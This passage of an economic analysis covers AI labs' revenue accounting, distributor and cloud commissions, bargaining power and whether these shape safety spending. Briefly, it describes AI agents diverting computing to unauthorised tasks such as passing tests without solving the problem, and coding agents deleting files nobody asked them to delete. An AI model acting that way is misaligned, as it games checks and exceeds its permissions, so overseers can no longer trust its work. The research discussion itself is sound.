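The last row explains part of the difference. Anthropic's $84 must cover a large computing bill, while OpenAI's $20 may be nearly all profit. If computing cost $68, Anthropic would have $16 left, slightly less than OpenAI's $20. So OpenAI's smaller share of the sale is poor evidence that it bargained badly.

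The accounting choice changes OpenAI's total much more than Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that recording only its own share would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. This is consistent with the 2025 figures, since $351 million is 7.7% of that year's revenue. Including the partners' share raised OpenAI's figure by 40%. Reporting the full sale adds only a little to the total of a lab that keeps 84%, but it multiplies revenue from those sales by five for a lab that keeps 20%. If OpenAI still kept 20% in October, the $20 billion gap implies that customers were buying its models through partners at a rate of $25 billion a year, of which OpenAI was keeping $5 billion.

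This calculation is approximate. Albergotti notes that the labs' shares vary by partnership, and 董 reports in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* that investors who tried to convert the figures concluded they lacked the data to do it accurately.

Annualised revenue causes further confusion because it scales a recent short period up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, it far exceeds what the company has taken in. 董 reports that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026, half the annualised rate it hoped to reach by December. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. Annualised figures are a poor guide to what a lab can afford, because it can pay its staff only out of money it has received or raised.

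### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports revenue before subtracting this payment, according to The Decoder. On revenue of $35 billion, the payment would be $7 billion. The agreement now caps the total that Microsoft can collect.

This payment is separate from Microsoft's share of Azure sales. OpenAI owes it even when someone subscribes on ChatGPT's own website and Microsoft does nothing to bring in the customer. Microsoft invested early and supplied the computing OpenAI needed before it had much revenue, and the payment is better understood as part of the price of that support. OpenAI had few other sources of so much money and computing at the time. It has many more now, but a long contract can keep the old terms in place.

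The cap makes the arrangement more like a debt. Until OpenAI reaches it, OpenAI pays $20 of each additional $100 in revenue. After that, it keeps the $20. Faster growth would let OpenAI reach the cap sooner without increasing the total it pays, so the cap preserves more of its long-run incentive to grow than an unlimited 20% share would.

### What a commission does to the margin on a subscription

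A distributor's commission is a share of the full price, but the lab has to pay it out of what is left after computing costs. Rijo reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a $20 subscription would cost the lab $9.60 in computing and leave $10.40. A 15% commission ($3) would reduce the remainder to $7.40, and a 30% commission ($6) would reduce it to $4.40, less than half of what the lab would have without a commission.

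The 48% figure is only an illustration. It is a company-wide ratio that includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, and the cost of serving a subscriber depends heavily on how much that person uses the assistant. The ratio also changes a lot. According to Sacra, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure costs, which puts those costs at about 58% of revenue.

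| How the customer pays $20 | Left with computing at 48% | Left with computing at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| On the lab's website, before card fees | $10.40 | $8.40 |
| App store with a 15% commission | $7.40 | $5.40 |
| App store with a 30% commission | $4.40 | $2.40 |

Some labs also owe an investor a share of revenue. If a lab that spent 48% of a $20 subscription on computing also had to pay an investor 20% of the full price, as OpenAI does to Microsoft, the investor would receive $4. After a 30% app store commission, the lab would have 40 cents left.

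Apple charges a lower rate after a subscription's first year, but many customers have left by then, which limits how much labs benefit. Labs therefore have a strong reason to sign people up on the web instead. A lab that receives $14 from a $20 subscription sold in an app could charge $14 plus card fees on its website and earn the same amount, so it has plenty of room to offer a discount.

Anthropic has little to lose from app store commissions. Subscriptions brought in $789 million of its 2025 revenue, and usage fees about $3.8 billion, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). Even if every subscriber had paid through an app store that charged 30%, the commissions would have been about $237 million, well below what Anthropic paid cloud providers. OpenAI could lose more. If its nearly 100 million subscribers pay an average of $10 a month, as assumed earlier, a 30% commission on all those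 payments would cost $3.6 billion a year. The actual cost must be much lower, since many people subscribe on the web.

### Owning both the model and the distribution

A company that owns both the lab and the distributor keeps all the value. When Google puts Gemini in its search engine, how it divides the profit is only a matter of internal accounting.

The combined company can also charge users less. In the earlier subscription example, a lab facing a 30% commission charged $25.71, while a company that owned both the assistant and the store would charge $24. Its profit would be only about 1% higher than the total earned by the separate lab and store, so in this example common ownership mainly changes who gets the profit.

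A distributor with its own model also has a stronger position in talks with outside labs. In the first bargaining example, the distributor's second-best model was worth 60. If it trains a model of its own that is worth 65, the lab's income drops from 35 to 32.5. Once the in-house model is worth more than 70, there is nothing to gain from a deal, so the distributor uses its own model. An outside lab can then reach those users only through its own app, even if the lab's model is better.

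A lab can also improve its bargaining position by building its own distribution. In the example where the distributor's second-best model is worth only 20, suppose OpenAI's planned phone raised the value of its own channel from 30 to 50. OpenAI's income from a deal would rise from 55 to 65, so the phone could be worth 10 a year in better terms even if the deal went ahead and hardly anyone bought one. Some of this spending is wasteful for society. A phone that people like is useful in itself, but a phone or model built mainly to improve a company's negotiating position moves money between companies and uses engineers and computing that could have done something else.

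### Clouds that are also investors and suppliers

Amazon and Google sell Claude, rent computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it and compete with it. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. Fortune (2026) put the paper value of Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation, which later funding more than doubled. Because the stake is so large, the 16% distribution fee is a poor measure of what Amazon gets from the relationship.

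Computing payments may matter more than the distribution fee. If running Claude costs $68 of a $100 sale and Anthropic buys all of that computing from Amazon, Amazon receives $84, including its $16 fee. Most of the $68 covers chips, buildings and electricity, but at a hypothetical 25% profit margin, Amazon would keep $17 of it in addition to the fee. Amazon could agree to a lower distribution fee and recover the money by charging more for computing, so comparing the two companies' bargaining power requires knowing both prices.

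Owning shares in a lab gives a cloud provider some reason to keep its fees low, but not much. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon's agreements limit it to 12% of Anthropic. If Amazon collected another $1 in fees from Anthropic, a 12% stake would lose about 12 cents of value, leaving Amazon about 88 cents ahead. The stake probably does more to discourage Amazon from excluding Claude altogether. The same is true of Google, which earns less when a cloud customer chooses Claude over Gemini but still collects a fee, some payment for computing and a gain on its shares.

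Cloud providers have little formal say over how Anthropic runs its business. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The cloud providers' influence comes from contracts. By Zinner's reading of the filing, another $15 billion in financing from Amazon becomes available in steps, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. If Anthropic fell out with Amazon as a supplier, it would therefore have trouble keeping Amazon as a source of money.

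Anthropic must also spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Its commitment to Google's cloud is about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These minimum payments weaken Anthropic's outside option, because it would still owe them if it moved its work to another supplier.

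They also protect it from hold-up. A lab that has launched a popular model needs computing immediately, and a supplier that knows this can raise its price. Anthropic had some experience of this in the third quarter of 2026, when it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. Its amended prospectus states that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A lab evidently pays more to stay free to leave, but some of the extra cost reflects a general shortage and the value of flexibility, so hold-up can't explain all of it.

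Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, which owns the rival assistant Grok, are easier to exit. Zinner reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, and that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper computing. But SpaceXAI could also threaten to cancel, and if it did cancel, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that is due to cost about $3.1 billion a month.

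Collecting customers' payments gives the cloud providers a further advantage. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, by 龙's account. A dispute could delay that money even where Anthropic had its own contract with the customer. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic, which it can choose to recover when they fall due by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, according to Zinner. The prospectus also warns that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing they allocate to it and how actively they promote Claude.

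The Nash-in-Nash method fits these agreements badly because each one affects the others. The method assumes that if Anthropic and Amazon failed to agree on a distribution fee, their other agreements would stay the same. But a serious dispute over the fee could also put Anthropic's computing power, financing and incoming payments at risk. Amazon could lose a very large customer and much of the value of its shares in Anthropic. Both companies therefore have strong reasons to settle, but Anthropic would probably be hurt sooner, because it can't serve any customers without computing power.

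## Does a lab with more bargaining power gain more from spending on safety?

Better terms with clients and distributors give a lab more money, and may also give it more reason to make its models safe. If a safer model is worth more to the companies that use it, a lab that keeps half of the extra value has a stronger incentive to invest in safety than one that keeps a tenth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes this argument. In its model, a lab with more bargaining power never invests less in safety, but when a weaker lab cuts back, its clients sometimes make up the difference.

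### A lab and its competing clients

Tsoy imagines one lab that sells access to its AI to several companies that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs. It may also give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The agency bears that cost and the lab doesn't, though both can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training. They act in four stages:

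1. The lab decides how many safety training examples to collect.
2. The lab negotiates an access fee with each client.
3. Each client decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

The fees follow the Nash-in-Nash method described earlier, and a client that reaches no deal does without the AI. With a subscription fee, which is a fixed sum on top of running costs, the lab receives a share φ of the client's gain from the AI. In the strict sense, φ is the lab's bargaining power. Accidents reduce the client's gain, so the lab can charge more for a safer model even though it never pays for accidents.

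However, the lab has already paid for its safety work by the time the talks begin. If that work is worth $100 to a client and φ is one half, the fee rises by only $50, which is another case of hold-up. A larger φ raises what the lab earns from each additional example without changing what the example costs, so more bargaining power never leads the lab to invest less.

The lab's examples help every client, but each one helps less than an example that a client collects for its own task. If the lab has n examples (counting the model's basic safety as one) and a client adds k, the client's effective safety is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The cost of avoidable accidents is proportional to 1 / (k + n^ρ)^β, where β is higher if safety is easier to learn. Each client tops up its effective safety to

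(βL / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

unless the lab's examples already take it that far. Here L is the profit that the client would lose to avoidable accidents if its effective safety were 1, and λ is what an example costs the client. With m clients and a cost of λₚ per example, the lab collects

(mφρλ / λₚ)^(1 / (1 − ρ)) examples if the clients also invest, or

(mφρβL / λₚ)^(1 / (1 + ρβ)) examples if they don't.

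### What happens if the lab's share halves

Tsoy doesn't estimate ρ or β. If both were, say, 0.5, 10,000 of the lab's examples would help a client as much as 100 of the client's own.

Suppose a lab has 20 clients and gets half of each client's gain. An example costs the lab $1 and a client $20. Accidents are costly enough that each client wants an effective safety of 250. The lab then collects 10,000 examples, and each client adds 150. The lab stops there because one more example would save each client 10 cents on its own data, or $2 in total, and the lab's half of that would only cover the example's $1 cost.

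If the lab's share falls to a quarter, it collects 2,500 examples, a drop of 75%. Each client gets only as much benefit from these as from 50 of its own, so it adds 200 and ends up as safe as before. The lab and its clients together now spend about $82,500 instead of $70,000 for the same safety, because the clients replace the lab's cheap examples with more expensive ones of their own.

The result is worse if clients do no safety work of their own. Suppose an example costs a client $60, and accidents cost it less than in the first case, so it relies on the lab. If the lab gets half of the gain, it again collects 10,000 examples, which gives each client an effective safety of 100. If it gets a quarter, it collects about 5,740, or 43% fewer. Effective safety falls by 24%, to 76, and avoidable accidents become about 15% more common. Clients still don't collect examples themselves, because the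 improvement isn't worth $60 an example to them.

These percentages depend on the assumed values. With β held at 0.5, the loss of effective safety in the second case ranges from about 12% when ρ is 0.2 to 35% when ρ is 0.9. A lab's bargaining power therefore matters most for safety work that carries over well from one use to another.

The table gives Tsoy's results for other changes. "Up" and "down" include the possibility of no change.

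| What increases | Lab's safety investment | Total effective safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's bargaining power | Up | Up |
| Profit that clients lose to avoidable accidents | Up | Up |
| Size of the clients' market | Up | Up |
| Number of clients | Up | Down when there are few clients, up when there are many |
| Clients' cost per safety example | Up | Down |
| Lab's cost per safety example | Down | Down |
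| Running costs and other costs that safety training can't reduce | Down | Down |

### Why the lab may still invest too little

In the first example, the cheapest way to reach an effective safety of 250 would be for the lab to collect 40,000 examples and each client to add 50. This would cost $60,000 in total, $10,000 less than they spend when the lab gets half of the gain. The clients would be better off paying the lab to do the extra work, but each one negotiates its fee separately, after the lab has decided.

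When clients add nothing, it is harder to say whether the lab invests too little. An agency with fewer accidents gains partly by taking customers from other agencies, so it may be willing to pay more for safety than the improvement is worth to the industry. In the second example, the lab collects 10,000 examples. If the clients' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the industry's total profit would be highest at about 3,500. The best number rises to about 15,300 if consumers' gains from better prices and more output count too. Neither number accounts for harm to consumers that no company pays for.

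### Outside options and commissions

A client with a better alternative pays the lab less, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the lab's incentive to invest in safety. Tsoy considers clients that could switch to another lab or to an open-weight model. Their fees fall, but the lab's safety investment stays the same as long as the lab remains in business. For example, a rival's offer might lower every fee by $1,000, but an extra $100 of value to the client would still raise the fee by $50. The incentive could even grow under the alternating-offers approach described earlier, because a client with a good enough alternative gets only what that alternative is worth, and the lab keeps all the value of any further improvement.

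The same reasoning applies to distributors. Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $80 million and brings in $100 million of extra subscription revenue. If an app store takes 30% of that revenue, the lab receives $70 million and loses $10 million. If the lab instead pays the distributor a fixed sum each year, it still gains $20 million from the measure, however large that sum is. A commission therefore weakens a lab's incentive to spend on safety that customers will pay for. A fixed payment leaves the lab with less money but doesn't change that incentive. Most of the charges described earlier, including app store commissions and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, are percentages.

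### Harms that Tsoy leaves out

Tsoy deals with fairly ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which have only a small effect on clients' costs. The analysis assumes similar clients, leaves out catastrophic risks, and depends on somebody in the chain paying for accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When a failure harms only outsiders, the client's costs may not rise, and the lab can't charge the client for preventing it.

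Tsoy finds that if the law merely moves some of the clients' existing liability to the lab, the lab raises its fees and everyone invests as much as before. Making the lab liable for harms that nobody paid for previously raises investment if training can prevent most of them. If it can't, the extra liability mainly makes the AI less profitable, and investment may fall.

### When clients can replace the lab's safety work

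*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a simpler supply chain, with one lab and one client that adapts the lab's technology. In the basic version of the model, revenue rises in proportion to the final product's safety, and the two companies share it. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done. Each company's contribution to safety is then proportional to its share of the revenue.

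More bargaining power for the lab makes the final product safer only when safety work costs the lab less than it costs the client. If it costs both the same, the revenue split doesn't change total safety. Suppose total safety is 50. A lab with 30% of the revenue contributes 15 and the client contributes 35. If the lab's share doubles to 60%, it contributes 30 and the client 20. But if safety work costs the lab half as much as it costs the client, the same change raises total safety from 65 to 80.

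Some of the most important safety work clearly depends on the lab. A travel agency can test a chatbot's advice on cancellations, but it can't do much about a model's knowledge of biological weapons or stop thieves from copying the model from the lab's servers. If the lab does less of this work, nobody downstream can make up for it. But most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal, so the work may add little to the revenue that the lab and its client share.

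A powerful lab can also use a badly designed rule to push safety work onto its client. In the example with equal costs, suppose the companies split the revenue equally, so each contributes 25 to safety. A regulator requires the client's product to reach a safety level of 49, slightly below the 50 it already achieves. The lab can then stop its safety work, because the client will do all 49 rather than lose the business. Safety falls slightly, the lab's profit rises by about 30%, and the client's profit nearly disappears. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and find that it happens over a wider range of standards when the lab gets more of the revenue. Suitable minimum standards for both companies can prevent it and even raise both companies' profits.

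In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard for clients never reduces the lab's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' findings to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Regulators should therefore check whether a standard could backfire, though it may not in practice.

### A lab with more to lose

High profits could also make a lab cautious about disasters that would end the business. Economists developed this argument for banks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had made American banks take more risk by lowering the value of their charters, which are their licences to operate. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, gave the idea a precise form. A bank can invest prudently or gamble. If a gamble fails,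 the regulator closes the bank, which loses all the profits it would have made later. The bank invests prudently as long as

the immediate gain from gambling ≤ the chance of failure × the present value of future profits

Suppose a lab could release a model three months early by skipping some tests. It would make $4 billion in extra sales and keep $2 billion after computing costs, but it would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the company. If the lab's future profits are worth $50 billion today, the added risk would cost it $2.5 billion on average, which is more than the $2 billion it would gain, so it waits.

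Now suppose a distributor takes 15% of all the lab's revenue. The gain from an early release falls by $600 million, to $1.4 billion. If the lab used to keep 30% of its revenue as profit, its future profits halve to $25 billion, and the added risk costs it $1.25 billion. That is less than the gain, so the lab releases the model early. The commission changes the decision because it takes half of the lab's long-run profit, which is what remains after training and salaries, but only 30% of the gain from an early release. A charge that reduced both by the same fraction would not change the decision.

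This argument depends on how far ahead the lab looks. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, an impatient bank needs higher profits before it will stop gambling. A lab that expects competitors to overtake it within a year may have little future profit to protect, even if it earns a lot today.

The lab must also be more worried about a disaster than about running out of money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of poor profits or liability for an accident. The company may take more care than is efficient if liability is the greater danger, but it takes too little if poor profits are, because spending on care makes bankruptcy more likely. Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, and Trout points out that making a product safer can also make it more profitable. But for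 harm to third parties, the argument seems to fit a lab that owes its cloud providers large minimum payments regardless of its sales. Better terms with distributors would make that lab less likely to run out of money, and so less tempted to cut safety spending.

A very powerful lab might also expect the government to rescue it. Trout notes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. In the example before any commission, if the lab expected a full rescue half of the time, an early release would cost it $1.25 billion on average instead of $2.5 billion, and it would no longer wait. Bargaining power makes a lab more valuable to its owners, but it could also make a rescue more likely, because more businesses would depend on the lab.

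### Harms larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that this limit weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 3% to 2%. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. A lab worth $50 billion would reduce its own expected loss by only $500 million, so it wouldn't pay for the measure. A lab worth $200 billion would pay, because its expected loss would fall by $2 billion. The more valuable lab is safer, but it would still refuse an equally effective measure that cost $3 billion.

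The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, under which a company isn't liable if it took proper care. If proper care includes the $1 billion measure, the lab worth $50 billion will pay for it, because otherwise it faces a 3% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. This works only if courts can tell what proper care is, and they may not agree on that for a new technology.

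In 2025 Trout asked whether a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, would bankrupt the frontier labs. It would not have bankrupted Google or Meta, but might well have bankrupted some of the startups. The leading startups have since become much more valuable, as the size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic suggests. If bargaining power raises a lab's value further, its owners will care about larger disasters, but they still won't take into account all the damage from a disaster that costs many times what the lab is worth. And if the scandal alone would destroy the company, the threat of a lawsuit gives them no additional reason to spend on safety.

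### Users who can't leave, and profits spent elsewhere

A lab may be profitable because its users have trouble leaving, in which case it loses less by disappointing them. Suppose a lab has 100 million users and makes $20 a year in profit from each. If users can switch easily and a serious failure drives away 10% of them, the failure costs the lab $200 million a year. If saved memories and connected accounts tie users to the assistant, the lab might make $40 from each and lose only 2% of them, which costs $80 million a year. The lab then makes twice the profit but has less than half as much financial reason to prevent the failure.

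Tsoy's results partly support this objection. Competing clients generally invest more in safety than they would if they set safety levels jointly to maximise the industry's profit. The 20 clients in the second example aim for nearly four times as much effective safety when they compete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that long-run reputation could also give labs a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies, though it notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in AI. Reputation presumably matters less to a lab whose users would stay anyway.

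How much a lab gains from spending on safety therefore depends on where its bargaining power comes from. A lab might get good terms from Apple because many people would refuse to use a worse assistant. If people stopped trusting that lab, it would lose both users and its position with Apple. A lab that gets the same terms because users can't move their data has the same income but would lose much less if trust fell.

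A lab could also pay its extra profit to shareholders, or use it to buy more computing power and train a larger model. Hellmann and colleagues describe how American banks that couldn't compete on interest rates in the 1960s and 1970s spent some of their profits on new branches, advertising and gifts to depositors. Labs might similarly use higher profits to compete for users through more capable models. Like the banks, they might not spend all their profits this way, but whatever they do spend no longer gives them a reason to be cautious.

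Extra computing might increase the danger. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies that hand computing power to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, and more diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Investors take that shared risk as given when they decide how much computing to buy, so they may buy too much. Pinter finds that people could be better off if companies together moved a little money from computing to checking their agents' work. In a version with two industries, however, the market can invest too little in one of them. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version, and their central answers imply that agents divert relatively little computing for now.

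## How much do labs spend on safety, and is money what limits it?

Frontier labs don't list safety spending separately in their accounts, so outsiders have to estimate it from computing, staff numbers and publications. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published a figure for safety computing and a detailed prospectus. Together, these imply that it spends several hundred million dollars every six months on computing for safety research, which is a small share of its revenue and a tiny share of its savings.

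### Anthropic's figure for safety computing

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it uses its computing. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety research, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. The share was about 12% when counting only AI-driven R&D.

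Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that is about $580 million. This estimate is rough because the sample week came just after the half-year ended, and one large training run could change the share a lot from week to week. Anthropic may also define R&D differently in the two documents.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing spent on safety doesn't measure its whole effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses hardly any computing but still earns a salary. Rijo puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300 and its stock-based pay for the half-year at $2.2 billion, or roughly $415,000 per person. If we assume that a tenth of the staff worked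 on safety, their stock-based pay alone would cost about $220 million. The computing used to screen customers' requests for dangerous uses would probably be an additional cost, since it is part of serving customers rather than research.

### Counts of staff and publications

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated AI companies' staffing and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds about 300 passengers, fewer than 6% of Anthropic's staff alone. But any headcount depends on whom it includes. An engineer who protects models from theft reduces a serious risk but may not have "safety" in their job title. Headcounts also mean less as AI does more of the work. According to 吕, by August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

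*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) instead estimates how the safety share of labs' publications changed over time. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all from before 2026. Finke used a Gemini model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly.

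Finke's method counts a short blog post the same as a major paper, and the three companies have different standards for what they post. One reader of a reposted version pointed out that the count omits Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could explain some of the fall. Another argued that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which is the work it matters most to compare safety research with. Suppose a lab publishes nine safety papers and one capabilities paper, and keeps another 90 capabilities projects secret. Safety would make up 90% of its publications but only 9% of its projects.

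### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over four years. Because the pledge excluded computing secured later, it would amount to only 2% of OpenAI's total if that total grew tenfold.

OpenAI didn't deliver even that. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

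Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so OpenAI could have moved some computing to the team without cancelling a release, but it seems to have preferred other uses.

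### Why safety spending is hard to define

Suppose a lab spends $50 million teaching its coding agent not to delete files that nobody asked it to delete. Customers will pay more for such an agent, and the same training might prevent a serious accident. Counting this as safety spending lets a lab raise its total by relabelling ordinary product work, but excluding it leaves out work that makes people safer. One could count only the work that a lab would do even if no customer noticed, but outsiders can't tell which work that is.

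To verify a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every computing job with its purpose, user, model and data, and separate work on capabilities from everything else. In their example, capabilities R&D takes 66% of a lab's computing normally and 20% during a slowdown. They argue that companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The logs would make it much easier to see what labs spend on capabilities, but they wouldn't directly give a figure for safety, because the remaining computing also includes serving customers.

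The cost of delay is even harder to estimate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of recent company choices that helped safety at a commercial cost. The list includes strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. If holding back a model had cost Anthropic 5% of its second-quarter revenue, it would have lost about $580 million in sales, as much as the estimated cost of six months of safety computing. Lower computing bills would have offset part of that loss.

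Companies have reasons to describe such sacrifices differently to different audiences. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei lists were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. He also argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus, which is for investors, plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety.

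### What Anthropic and OpenAI can afford

The table compares the estimate for safety computing with other amounts from Anthropic's accounts, which Kahn and Rijo report. The commission is hypothetical.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Multiple of estimated safety computing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety research (estimate) | $0.58 billion | 1 |
| Five extra points of commission on all revenue | $0.81 billion | 1.4 |
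| Computing to serve customers | $2.4 billion | 4 |
| Computing for all R&D | $9.7 billion | 17 |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 28 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of June | $131.7 billion | 226 |

A few points of commission couldn't have forced Anthropic to cut safety research in 2026. Five points would have cost more than all of its safety computing, but its savings could have paid for safety computing at the same rate for more than a century. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion and notes that it still held nearly all of the $141 billion it had raised.

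Anthropic could also have done more safety research without spending more in total. It spent four times as much on computing for R&D as on computing for customers, so safety researchers compete for chips mainly with the people building the next model. Doubling safety's share of R&D computing from 6% to 12% would have taken about 6% of the computing used for other R&D.

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, but it expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI, reported results for the third quarter of 2025 that implied OpenAI had lost roughly $12 billion that quarter. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some of which was still at the planning stage. That would average $175 billion a year. Five percentage points of commission on $35 billion of revenue would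 be $1.75 billion, or 1% of that annual average. While OpenAI plans to spend so far ahead of its revenue, its investors have much more influence than its distributors over what it can afford.

### When a few points of commission could matter

Suppose a lab can't raise more money, holds $15 billion and loses $10 billion a year. Its cash will last 18 months. If it has $35 billion of annual revenue and negotiates the commission on that revenue down by five percentage points, its annual loss falls to $8.25 billion and its cash lasts almost 22 months. With almost four more months, the lab might avoid cutting research that earns nothing in the near term, including much of the work on harm to third parties.

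Commissions can also matter to a rich lab if its managers want to report a profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, or 8.4% of revenue, according to Rijo. Five extra percentage points of commission would have removed more than half of that profit. In the third quarter, its revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay, was 11%, according to Mowshowitz. Five extra points would have removed almost half of that margin. Shareholders in a listed company may care about lower profits even when the company has plenty of cash. Anthropic's results don't show whether it has ever cut safety research to improve them.

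Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments under long cloud computing contracts at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion including deals to lease chips. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash would cover 28% of the lower figure. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments described earlier, and would have to look for savings in costs it could still change, such as staff. Computing for safety could become cheaper in that case, because a lab that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them can lend idle ones to safety researchers at almost no extra cost. However, the lab might prefer to use them to train a larger model.

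Smaller labs have less money to spend on safety. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D computing in a year. At Anthropic's 6% share, their safety computing would cost about $8 million and $13 million. Some safety work costs about the same whatever the size of the lab. If a proper set of tests for dangerous abilities cost $20 million, it would equal 14% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D computing, but only about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on it in six months. A 15% commission would take $15 million from a lab with $100 million of revenue, enough to pay for most of those tests. But even MiniMax and Z.ai could raise money, as both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

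A lab might eventually have the money for more computing but find no chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The leading labs together probably used less than half, so they could still get more by outbidding other users. If their share keeps growing, the output of chip factories will limit them, and they will have to take extra chips for safety research from training or from customers. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each $1 it spent on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, so taking chips from customers would be very expensive.

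### Whether safety spending rose with revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. No comparable series exists for its safety spending, but that almost certainly rose too. The estimated $580 million for safety computing in half of 2026 is more than the company's revenue for all of 2024.

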